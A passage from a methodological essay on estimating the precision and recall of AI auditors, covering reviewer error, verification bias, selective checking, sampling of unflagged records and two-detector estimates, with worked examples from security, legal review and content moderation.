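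Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last so long because they prevent the alerts that usually lead people to review a rule. They did not test this explanation. Their counts come from an automatic method, which had a precision of 83% and a recall of 91% when one of the researchers checked it against 120 hand-labelled changes.

AI auditors can develop the same problem if their developers turn dismissed flags into exceptions in the instructions or into training examples. Suppose that the analysts from Eindhoven who worked as usual review the 400 checkable flags in the running example, that each dismissal becomes an exclusion for flags like it, and that the next batch of records is just like the first. The analysts dismiss 82 correct flags, so the auditor's recall falls from 80% to 64%. Its precision across all flags rises only from 40% to 41%. But if the analysts are consistent,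 the auditor will now seem perfect to them, because they will confirm every flag that they can check, up from 42% before.

An organisation can limit the damage by giving each exclusion an expiry date and by letting the auditor keep recording excluded flags without sending them to reviewers. Somebody can then periodically check a random sample of these flags.

### Trusting the machine too much, or the expert

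Reviewers may also confirm a flag because the machine raised it. In experiments that Layman and Roden review, people followed an alarm at roughly the same rate whether they were told it was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. When people lacked the information to check an alarm, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. Reviewers of an AI auditor's unconfirmable flags also lack that information, and those who feel obliged to give a verdict may likewise confirm every flag or reject them all.

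Moosmann and colleagues collected some explanations of this kind. When asked why an alarm was real, some analysts repeated its name, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted in the software's own output. Others wrote that the security software had recognised the file as malicious, which would be true of any alarm from that software. These verdicts were right, but the analysts could have given the same reasons for a false alarm.

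At the extreme, reviewers who always agreed with the auditor would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and would report a precision of 100% for any auditor. AI auditors may make reviewers more likely to agree with false flags than older software does, because they can write a persuasive argument for each flag. To detect this, testers need flags they know are false, with arguments as convincing as the auditor's usual ones, because a reviewer who always agrees will get every correct flag right.

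The opposite mistake is to assume that the expert is right whenever the expert and the AI auditor disagree. Suppose an auditor reports an error in a long physics calculation, and the physicist who wrote it insists there is none. If the physicist is wrong, a tester who uses the physicist's verdict as the answer key will count a correct flag as false, and the auditor's measured precision will be too low.

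Answer keys in security can be doubtful too. Moosmann and colleagues count one of their six alarms, about a Windows connection test, as false, and nine of the twelve analysts agreed. According to a footnote, however, it was a true alarm, because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' overall score falls from 83% to 75%.

Cases in which a strong auditor and an expert disagree are therefore worth rechecking. But rechecking only the disagreements favors the auditor, because it can turn some of the auditor's apparent mistakes into successes and never uncovers a mistake that the auditor and the expert share. Whoever rechecks the disagreements should also recheck a random sample of the agreements. Rechecking works best where redoing the work can settle a dispute, as in physics. If the disagreement is about whether a doctor telephoned a clerk,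 rereading the same file won't help.

### A protocol for reviewing flags

The first step is to hide the auditor's opinion from reviewers until they have formed their own. They read the record and the rule, give a verdict, and then read the auditor's argument, after which they may revise their verdict. The organisation keeps both verdicts. The queue should also include some unflagged records, so that reviewers cannot assume the auditor flagged every record they see. If a record is too long to search, reviewers can see the passage the auditor cited, but not the accusation. Reviewers should cite the evidence for each verdict rather than just write "looks normal".

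A second person then reviews a random sample of the flags, perhaps one in five, without seeing the first verdict. If every flag is either right or wrong, one of the two reviewers is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of flags, their average error rate is therefore at least 5%. The real rate may be much higher, because two reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake.

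Known cases give a more direct measure if there are enough of them. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 flags known to be correct, and estimating a similar specificity takes another 60 known to be false. For one reviewer with 400 ordinary flags to check, these 120 cases add 30% more work. Several reviewers can split the known cases if the organisation needs only their average error rate, but an average would have hidden the range from 38% to 89% among the analysts in Eindhoven. The known cases should be mixed into the ordinary queue and look like everything else in it, since people may take more care when they know they are being tested. The organisation can later use the resulting error rates to correct its estimate of the auditor's precision.

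There is no standard limit on how many flags a person can review in a day. Layman and Roden's participants spent about 20 seconds on each alarm, whereas the senior analysts in Eindhoven allowed ten minutes. An organisation can compare reviewers' accuracy on cases with known answers early and late in a shift, and set its own limit below the point where accuracy drops.

A limit means that some flags will go unreviewed, so somebody has to choose which ones to review. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking alerts by risk and letting analysts work down the list until their time runs out. On eight collections of alerts, the best ranking placed a true alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a ranking by the severity level that each rule's author had assigned. The study did not test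 the ranking's effect on analysts. Ranking by risk is a sensible way to find attacks quickly, but the flags at the top of the list are more likely to be correct than the rest, so their precision is a poor estimate of the auditor's overall precision. An organisation that wants to measure overall precision should set aside part of its reviewing time for flags chosen at random.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to answer "cannot tell" and to say what is missing, such as a file, an explanation from the person involved, or specialist knowledge. Offering the option may not be enough. Layman and Roden's participants could answer "I don't know", but did so in only 25 of 2,704 decisions, even though about a quarter of their other answers were wrong. It may help to tell reviewers that "cannot tell" will not count against them, and to include a few flags with the deciding evidence removed. A reviewer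 who confidently confirms or dismisses those flags is guessing, and probably does the same with some of the unaltered flags.

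## Estimating precision when only some flags can be confirmed

In the running example, reviewers can check 400 of the auditor's 1,000 flags, and they confirm 240 of those. The estimated precision is therefore 60%, but the true figure is 40%. Although the reviewers made no mistakes, the estimate is too high because only 160 (about 27%) of the 600 flags they could not check are correct.

Overall precision is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

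precision = 0.4 × (precision of checked flags) + 0.6 × (precision of unchecked flags).

Reviewers checked 40% of the flags and found 60% of those correct, so confirmed flags make up 24% of the total. If every unchecked flag is wrong, precision is 24%, and if every one is right, it is 84%. Partial identification means reporting this whole range when the data don't determine a single value. The range is always as wide as the share of flags that nobody checked, here 60 percentage points. Raising ten times as many flags would not narrow it if reviewers could still check only 40% of them.

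An organisation can narrow the range by making assumptions about the unchecked flags. If unchecked flags are right no more often than checked ones, precision is at most 60%. If at least one unchecked flag in ten is right, precision is at least 30%. Anyone who reports a narrower range should state the assumptions used, so that readers who doubt them can go back to the wider range.

Reporting single figures without a range has caused problems in software security before. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) cite two software library studies whose results later researchers found to be largely incorrect. Both studies used automated tools to process more code than people could check, and neither reported how uncertain its results were. Mezzi and colleagues recommend calculating the best and worst performance that a tool's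 known error rates allow.

### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error that arises when the items people check differ from the items they do not. It is familiar in medicine. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, and 100 of the scans look suspicious. Doctors order a biopsy for 90 of the patients with suspicious scans, but for only 90 of the 900 whose scans look normal. The biopsies find the disease in 60 patients with suspicious scans and three with normal ones. The scan seems to have caught 60 of 63 cases, a sensitivity of 95%. However, only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so about 30 of the 900 probably have the disease.

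*Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) proposed a correction that scales up each group separately. This gives about 67 ill patients with suspicious scans and 30 with normal ones, so the sensitivity falls to 69%.

The same method works for flags. The analyst sorts them into groups, finds the share of checked flags that are correct in each group, and applies that share to the whole group. Suppose the auditor's flags are of two kinds:

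| Kind of flag | Flags | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 350 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 245 |
| Improper access to a file | 650 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 195 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 240 (60%) | 440 |

The corrected precision is 44%, much closer to the true value than the original estimate of 60%. Most of that estimate's error arose because flagged duplicate payments are easier to check and more often real.

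The correction assumes that, within each group, checked and unchecked flags are equally likely to be right. That assumption fails here, because the method predicts 200 correct flags among the 600 unchecked ones and there are only 160. It will often fail for AI auditors, since whatever makes a flag hard to check may also affect whether it is right. If records are incomplete, the auditor may be guessing, which makes unchecked flags less likely to be right than checked ones. If a wrongdoer has deleted the evidence, the flags that nobody can check may be the most likely to be right. We cannot tell which of these is happening from the checked flags alone.

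### Selective checking in practice

The findings from Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software were checked selectively. The 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, out of 37,966 candidates. Without assumptions about the other 31,590, precision could be anywhere from 16% to 99%.

The true value is unlikely to be near either end, but there is no good reason to expect 94.2%, because the process gives priority to serious flaws. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical in severity. In a table of 1,868 reviewed findings it published in November, the share was 77%.

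That table also shows how selection can make a model look better. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and at least high in severity. So they agreed that the severity was at least high for 69% of the real findings, compared with 96% in the November table. The models may have improved, but the November table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to the software's maintainers or plans to report. Findings that reviewers downgraded were probably less likely to be included.

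Anthropic estimated from the May figures that its model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, by applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings were like the assessed ones. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected similarly to an earlier figure of 89% agreement on severity in 198 reports. It argued that outsiders cannot judge such results without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

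### Resolving more flags

The most direct way to narrow the range is to resolve more flags. Each confirmed flag raises the lower limit, and each refuted flag reduces the upper limit. Suppose the organisation in the running example hires specialists and gets permission to open some closed files. The specialists resolve 200 of the 600 unchecked flags and find that 50 of those 200 are right. Precision must now be between 29% and 69%.

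Waiting for later events can also help, though they mostly raise the lower limit on precision. For software flaws, the usual event is a patch. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact than the number of findings that reviewers confirm. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them. Counting every unpatched report as false would give a precision of 12%, but that figure would mostly reflect the maintainers' workload.

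### Evidence that a program can check

An organisation can also ask the auditor to supply evidence that a program can check. For a software flaw, this might be a test case that crashes the software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that early attempts to find flaws with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false positives to be used widely. Newer systems write and run test cases, so they can dismiss suspected flaws that they cannot reproduce.

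This works best when success has an exact definition. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead gives the example of memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects this, so a test case either triggers the tool or does not. Mozilla still had a few false positives.

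A working test case proves that something happens, but not that it matters. In November 2026, an Anthropic service sent the maintainers of curl 45 reports of security vulnerabilities, each with a test case. The maintainers went through all 45, so selective checking could not affect the result. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
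| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service's precision was 91% if any real problem counted as a correct flag, but 11% if only vulnerabilities counted. Part of the difference is because the project had recently raised its standard for vulnerabilities. Following the advice in the report that was completely wrong would have introduced the flaw it described.

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the faulty code. Its 94.2% is therefore more comparable to curl's 91% than to the 11%.

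In mathematics, the evidence can be a formal proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, and one person reading a line every ten seconds would need more than 20 years of full-time work to finish it. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*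 (2026).

Such a certificate shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. If someone accidentally wrote a definition that no zeros satisfied, the formal statement would be true but worthless. Readers must also trust the checking software, so independent checks are useful. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading the proof.

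Sometimes the evidence for a flag is short enough to check by hand. One flag in *To Err Is Human*, the study of mistakes in published AI papers, concerned a theorem that a certain method always gives different graphs different representations. The AI checker found a gap in the proof. A human reviewer then found two different graphs, each with two unconnected points, for which the method produces the same numbers. Anyone who can follow the arithmetic can confirm that the theorem is false without trusting the checker or the reviewer.

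An auditor of ordinary records could supply a database query that returns two payments for the same invoice. The query would prove that both payments exist, but not that the second was improper, since the supplier may have agreed to be paid in instalments. If the auditor's developers discard every flag that lacks such evidence, its precision will rise, but they will also discard violations it had found.

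Suppose that later events confirm 20 more flags in the running example and machine-checkable evidence confirms another 60.

| Step | Confirmed | Refuted | Unresolved | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 240 | 160 | 600 | 24% to 84% |
| Specialists and closed files | 290 | 310 | 400 | 29% to 69% |
| Later events | 310 | 310 | 380 | 31% to 69% |
| Machine-checkable evidence | 370 | 310 | 320 | 37% to 69% |

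The organisation has now resolved 280 additional flags, and the range is still 32 points wide.

### Choosing flags at random

Resolving a random sample of the unchecked flags narrows the estimate much more for the same effort. Suppose the organisation picks 60 of the 600 unchecked flags at random and does whatever it takes to resolve them, such as interviewing the people involved. If 16 of the 60 are right, the estimated precision is 27% for the unchecked flags and 40% overall. The 95% confidence interval for overall precision runs from about 33% to 47%, which is less than half as wide as the range left after resolving 280 flags that were not chosen at random.

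This depends on resolving nearly all of the sample. If 15 of the 60 flags cannot be resolved and 12 of the other 45 are right, overall precision could be anywhere from 36% to 51%, before accounting for sampling error. Leaving out the 15 would reintroduce verification bias.

Anthropic could use the same approach. If reviewers could resolve a random sample of 400 of its 31,590 unreviewed findings, they could estimate the precision of the whole group to within about five percentage points. Those 400 reviews would be more useful for this estimate than the 6,376 the firms have already done.

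To draw a stratified sample, the analyst divides the flags into groups, for example by kind or severity, and samples at random from each. The analyst then weights each group's result by the number of flags in the group. Stratifying ensures that a small but important group gets enough reviews, and it lets reviewers spend more time on the groups where they are least sure of the answer.

An AI model can help choose which flags people review. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers how to check whether an updated model is worse than its predecessor, and lets an AI judge decide which items people should label. Every eligible item must have some minimum chance of selection, and the decision to label it must come before anyone knows the label. A biased judge then wastes reviewers' time but does not invalidate the result. In a precision estimate, each reviewed flag would be weighted by the inverse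 of its chance of selection, so a flag with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten.

Readers also need to know which flags could have been selected for review. *To Err Is Human* ran its checker on 2,500 papers, and the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers reviewed every flag in 60 papers, all drawn from those in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake. Such papers made up between 24% and 36% of the total, depending on the journal or conference. The precision of 83.2% therefore applies to those papers, and precision could be higher or lower for the rest.

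If the 316 reviewed flags were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 79% to 87%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because false flags can share a cause. Many arose from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square root sign, and either could produce several false flags in one paper. The reviewers had built the checker themselves, which might have made them more willing to accept its findings.

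### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far, the calculations have treated every verdict as correct. If reviewers' error rates are known, a formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978) can correct for them. Reviewers confirm some correct flags and some false ones, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

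Suppose reviewers confirm 60% of the flags they check, and their sensitivity is 0.9 and their specificity 0.8. The auditor's true precision is then (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57%. Mistakes by the analysts in Eindhoven who worked as usual would have reduced the auditor's apparent precision from 60% to 42%, and the formula corrects it back to 60%.

The correction can raise or lower the estimate. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 overstate precision when the true precision is below 67% and understate it when the true precision is higher. If the reviewers in *To Err Is Human* had those error rates, the checker's true precision would be about 90%, not 83%. If they instead accepted 95% of correct flags and half of the false ones, it would be about 74%. The study did not measure its reviewers' error rates, so its data fit either figure.

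The formula becomes unreliable when reviewers do little better than chance. Its denominator is 0.7 in the example above, but only 0.2 for reviewers with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. An error of two points in the observed rate would then become an error of ten points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator also magnifies the bias that arises when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another model where the rates differ. Reviewers' error rates could easily change if a new version of an auditor argues more persuasively for its false flags.

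One response is to let the error rates vary. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, and has a version in which these rates can differ between groups of items. A simpler check is to repeat the calculation with different rates. If the specificity in the example were between 0.75 and 0.85, the true rate would be between 54% and 60%.

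The error rates themselves come from a limited number of known cases, which adds to the uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that takes this into account. Let p be the observed rate among n reviewed flags and t the corrected rate. Let Se be the sensitivity, measured on m₁ flags known to be correct, and Sp the specificity, measured on m₀ flags known to be false. The variance of t is approximately

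[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)².

The terms in the square brackets reflect, in order, the limited numbers of reviewed flags, known false flags and known correct flags. The 95% interval is t plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with small adjustments for limited samples.

With 400 reviewed flags and 60 known cases of each type, the interval in the example runs from 46% to 69%. An analyst who ignored reviewers' mistakes would have reported 55% to 65%. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials at each of 21 true rates. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval nearly always missed it except at a few rates.

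They also show how to divide a fixed number of known cases. In the example, a roughly equal split is best. If reviewers confirmed only 20% of flags, there should be nearly six times as many known false flags as known correct ones, because most of the reviewers' mistakes would then be on false flags.

All of this concerns only the flags that reviewers can check. In the running example, correcting the 60% to 57% moves the possible range for all 1,000 flags from 24–84% to 23–83%, so the unchecked flags matter far more than the reviewers' mistakes.

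### Using an AI judge to save reviewers' time

An AI judge can read many more flags than people can, and people can then check a sample of its verdicts. Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine the two:

estimate = judge's rate on the unreviewed flags + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the reviewed flags.

Suppose people review a random 100 of the 400 checkable flags and confirm 58, while the judge accepts 61 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample is three percentage points too high. If it accepts 63% of the other 300 flags, the estimated precision is 63% − 3%, or 60%.

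The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, as long as people choose the sample at random and label it correctly. A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on people's labels alone, but the analyst can avoid this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight.

This correction is needed even when a judge agrees with people at a high rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge that is right 90% of the time can misestimate a model's score by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Such a judge could therefore rank two auditors in the wrong order if their true precision differed by less than 20 points. The problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the systems it compares. If each question has two possible answers, and every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does plus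 some others, the best system disagrees with the judge most often and is ranked last.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that if such a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with people's can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

The savings depend on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the share of labels saved is the square of that correlation. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 saves about half the labels when 60% of flags are correct. If the auditor is right 95% of the time and the judge correctly assesses 90% of both correct and false flags, the judge saves only about a quarter of the labels. It rejects 14% of the flags, and about two-thirds of those rejections are mistakes.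 In experiments with an exam-style test and a conversation test, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The alternative is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the judge's verdicts instead of the reviewers', using people's labels to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same labels to estimate the rate directly. They calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both before it can do better than the direct estimate, even with unlimited verdicts. At 90%, it does better only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which of two AI replies is better, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

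The two methods can give different answers when the labelled flags are not a random sample. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 reads the 600 unchecked flags in the running example and accepts 232 of them, or 39%. On the 400 checked flags, it accepted 62% while people confirmed 60%. Prediction-powered inference would therefore subtract two points from the 39%, and combining the resulting 37% with the 60% for checked flags gives an overall precision of 46%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct answer, 40%, because it does not require checked and unchecked flags to be right equally often.

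This estimate assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on checked and unchecked flags, which is doubtful if the judge cannot see the missing files either. If its specificity on the unchecked flags were really 0.6, it would accept 320 of them, and the same calculation would give an overall precision of 53%. Somebody would have to resolve a random sample of the unchecked flags to find out whether the rates match.

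## Estimating recall from violations the auditor missed

Checking flags, however many, cannot show how many violations the auditor missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any system that selects items from a larger collection. Suppose two organisations have identical flags and identical verdicts on them, but every unflagged record is clean in the first and contains a violation in the second. Any calculation that used only the flags and verdicts would give the same recall for both. To estimate recall, somebody has to examine unflagged records or make assumptions about them.

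### Sampling the unflagged records

The most direct method is to review a random sample of the unflagged records and scale up the result. Lawyers call this an elusion test. In large lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, and software often chooses which documents people read. The test estimates how many relevant documents the search missed.

In the running example, suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged records and find two violations. Each sampled record represents 49.5 unflagged records, so the auditor missed an estimated 99 violations. It caught 400, so its estimated recall is 400 ÷ (400 + 99), or about 80%.

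That is almost exactly right, but only by luck. A sample of this size would contain no violations about 13% of the time, and four or more about as often. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed violations runs from about 12 to 358. Recall also depends on how many of the 1,000 flags are correct:

| What is known about the flags | Correct flags | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 53% to 97% |
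| The result of resolving 60 unchecked flags chosen at random | 330 to 470 | 48% to 98% |
| Only the verdicts on the 400 checkable flags | 240 to 840 | 40% to 99% |

Even if reviewers knew exactly which flags were correct, the range for recall would still be 44 percentage points wide, so the best way to narrow it is to read more unflagged records. Assuming 400 correct flags, if reviewers read 20,000 unflagged records and found 20 violations, recall would be between 72% and 87%. Reading that many records at 12 an hour would take one person nearly 1,700 hours.

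Legal reviewers often use much smaller samples. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), there is an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents because that many are enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the unread pile to within two percentage points. But two percentage points of 99,000 records is 1,980 records, nearly four times the number of violations in the running example. The actual margin is smaller when violations are rare, but it can still be large compared with the number of violations.

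A low rate of violations among unflagged records can also make recall seem higher than it is. In the running example, only about 0.1% of the unflagged records contain a violation, but those records account for a fifth of all violations.

### The rule of three

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no violations in a random sample of n records, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3 ÷ n. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

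If a sample of 2,000 unflagged records contained no violations, up to 0.15% of all unflagged records, or about 148, could therefore still contain them. With 400 correct flags, recall would be at least 73%. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warned that small samples with no relevant documents can make recall falsely appear perfect.

The organisation can also use the rule to choose a sample size. To show that recall is at least 90%, it would have to rule out more than 44 missed violations, which would take a sample of about 6,750 records with no violations. If the sample contained even one, it would usually fail to show 90% recall. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, reviewers read 300 of 70,000 excluded items. The upper limit on missed relevant items is 853 if the reviewers find none, 1,287 if they find one, and 1,668 if they find two.

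Without further assumptions, reviewers cannot avoid most of this work by choosing records more cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that, to rule out m or more missed items in a pile of N, reviewers must read a number of items proportional to N ÷ m, even if they choose each item based on what they have already found. When there are no missed items, a simple random sample needs only a constant factor more than the minimum.

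### When reviewers misjudge the sample

Reviewers' mistakes affect an elusion test far more than a precision estimate, because nearly every record in the sample is clean. Suppose the analysts from Eindhoven who worked as usual, with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 95%, review the 2,000 records. They would report about 100 false violations. Scaling up would give an estimate of about 5,000 missed violations and a recall of 7%.

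A second person can recheck those 100 records with fairly little effort. The opposite mistake, overlooking a real violation, is much harder to catch because it could be in any of the other 1,900 records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the upper limit on missed items by the reviewers' lowest plausible sensitivity. If reviewers with a sensitivity of 66% find two violations, the limit rises from 358 to 542, and recall could be as low as 42%.

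*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly elusion tests can go wrong. Ten barristers used two competing software tools to search 169,000 documents from a lawsuit over an insurance company's failure. After searching with a commercial tool, they ran the elusion tests that its provider recommended. An independent reviewer then reread the same elusion samples and, without seeing the earlier verdicts, did a broader check that included documents the barristers had marked as relevant or irrelevant.

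| Request for documents | Recall from the elusion test | Same sample, independent reviewer | Recall from the broader check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 points higher than the broader check on five requests and 14 points lower on the sixth. On request 9, recall was 91% when one person read the sample and 40% when another person did. Two of the researchers had developed the competing tool, so they had an interest in showing that the commercial tool and its recommended test performed badly. But the disagreement between two people reading the same sample doesn't depend on which tool is better.

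Part of the problem is that an elusion test covers only documents that nobody has read. It treats every document that reviewers marked as relevant as a correct find, and ignores relevant documents that they read and rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from a professional association for legal document specialists, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

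| Group | Documents | Actually relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test would give an estimated recall of 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000). Sampling all three groups would give 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000). According to ACEDS, two US courts have rejected proposals to use an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups.

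A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a real review of 45,004 documents. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the review team's elusion test indicated a recall of 100%, but an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. The expert also changed his mind about ten documents he had rejected, deciding they were relevant after seeing an AI tool's reasons. If his second judgment was right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

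The same gap can appear with an AI auditor. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a correct flag, nobody counts the violation as found, and a sample of unflagged records won't include it. An organisation that wants to estimate the recall of the whole process, including its reviewers, should also sample the dismissed flags.

An elusion test therefore assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers judge it correctly. Software may not check the second assumption. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used legal review product, says that the product's calculations treat the human decision as correct when it differs from the AI's, and recommends checking the reviewers separately.

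### Sampling by score

Reviewers in an elusion test spend most of their effort on records that are obviously clean. If a model can score how suspicious each unflagged record looks, reviewers can read more of the suspicious ones and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. The company wants to know what share of views went to images or videos that broke a particular policy. Each item receives a weight,

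weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε),

where the exponents v and g control how strongly the sample favours popular and suspicious items, and ε is a small positive number that gives even the least suspicious items a chance of selection. An item's chance p of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. An AI model labels the sampled items, and the estimate is

share of views = sum of (views ÷ p) for violating items ÷ sum of (views ÷ p) for all sampled items.

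Dividing by p corrects for the oversampling, just as it does for flags with unequal chances of review, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Over a year of daily runs, using the score increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

The estimate's precision can improve by much less than a factor of 6 to 11. Suppose the 5,000 most suspicious unflagged records in the running example contain 80 of the 100 missed violations, and the other 94,000 contain 20. Reviewers read 1,000 records from each group. On average they find 16 violations in the suspicious group, compared with two in an ordinary sample of 2,000. But the standard error of the estimated number of missed violations falls only from about 70 to 47. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other group, where each violation reviewers find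 adds 94 to the estimate.

The auditor's own scores may not help much in finding the violations it missed, because it often rated them as harmless. Scores from a different system are more likely to flag them. But reviewers still have to sample the low-scoring records, since both systems may have missed the same violations.

The method assumes that every record has a known, nonzero chance of being selected and that the labels are correct. Leipus (2026) simulated content moderation with imperfect classifiers and human moderators in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*. In the simulations, targeted sampling could make estimates much less variable, but it could also bias them when the classifier's error rates or cut-off scores were poorly matched to the true rate of violations.

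Pinterest's daily samples for three policies contain 10,000 to 100,000 items, which would be impractical for people to label. According to Dobi and colleagues, using an AI model cut costs by more than 90%. The company sends some of the items to people to check the model. When violations are rare, it has to measure the false positive rate very accurately, because even a low rate can produce more false reports than correct ones.

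### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture, a method from biology, estimates the number of missed violations without anybody reading the unflagged records. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of a later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

With two detectors, A and B, the formula is

total violations = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

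A's estimated recall is therefore the share of B's violations that A also found. B could be a second AI system, staff complaints, or outside reports like those that revealed attacks the supercomputing centre's alerts had missed. Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same design or code.

The formula assumes conditional independence, which here means that A is no more likely to find a violation that B found than one that B missed. This assumption often fails because some violations are easier for any auditor to find. Suppose that 400 of the 500 violations in the running example are easy and 100 are hard. A finds 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, while B finds 30% and 5%.

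| | Violations | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 380 | 120 | 114 |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 500 | 400 | 125 | 115 |

The formula gives a total of 400 × 125 ÷ 115, or 435, so A's estimated recall is 92%. Its true recall is 80%. The estimate is too high because A is more likely to find easy violations, which make up 96% of the violations B found but only 80% of all violations.

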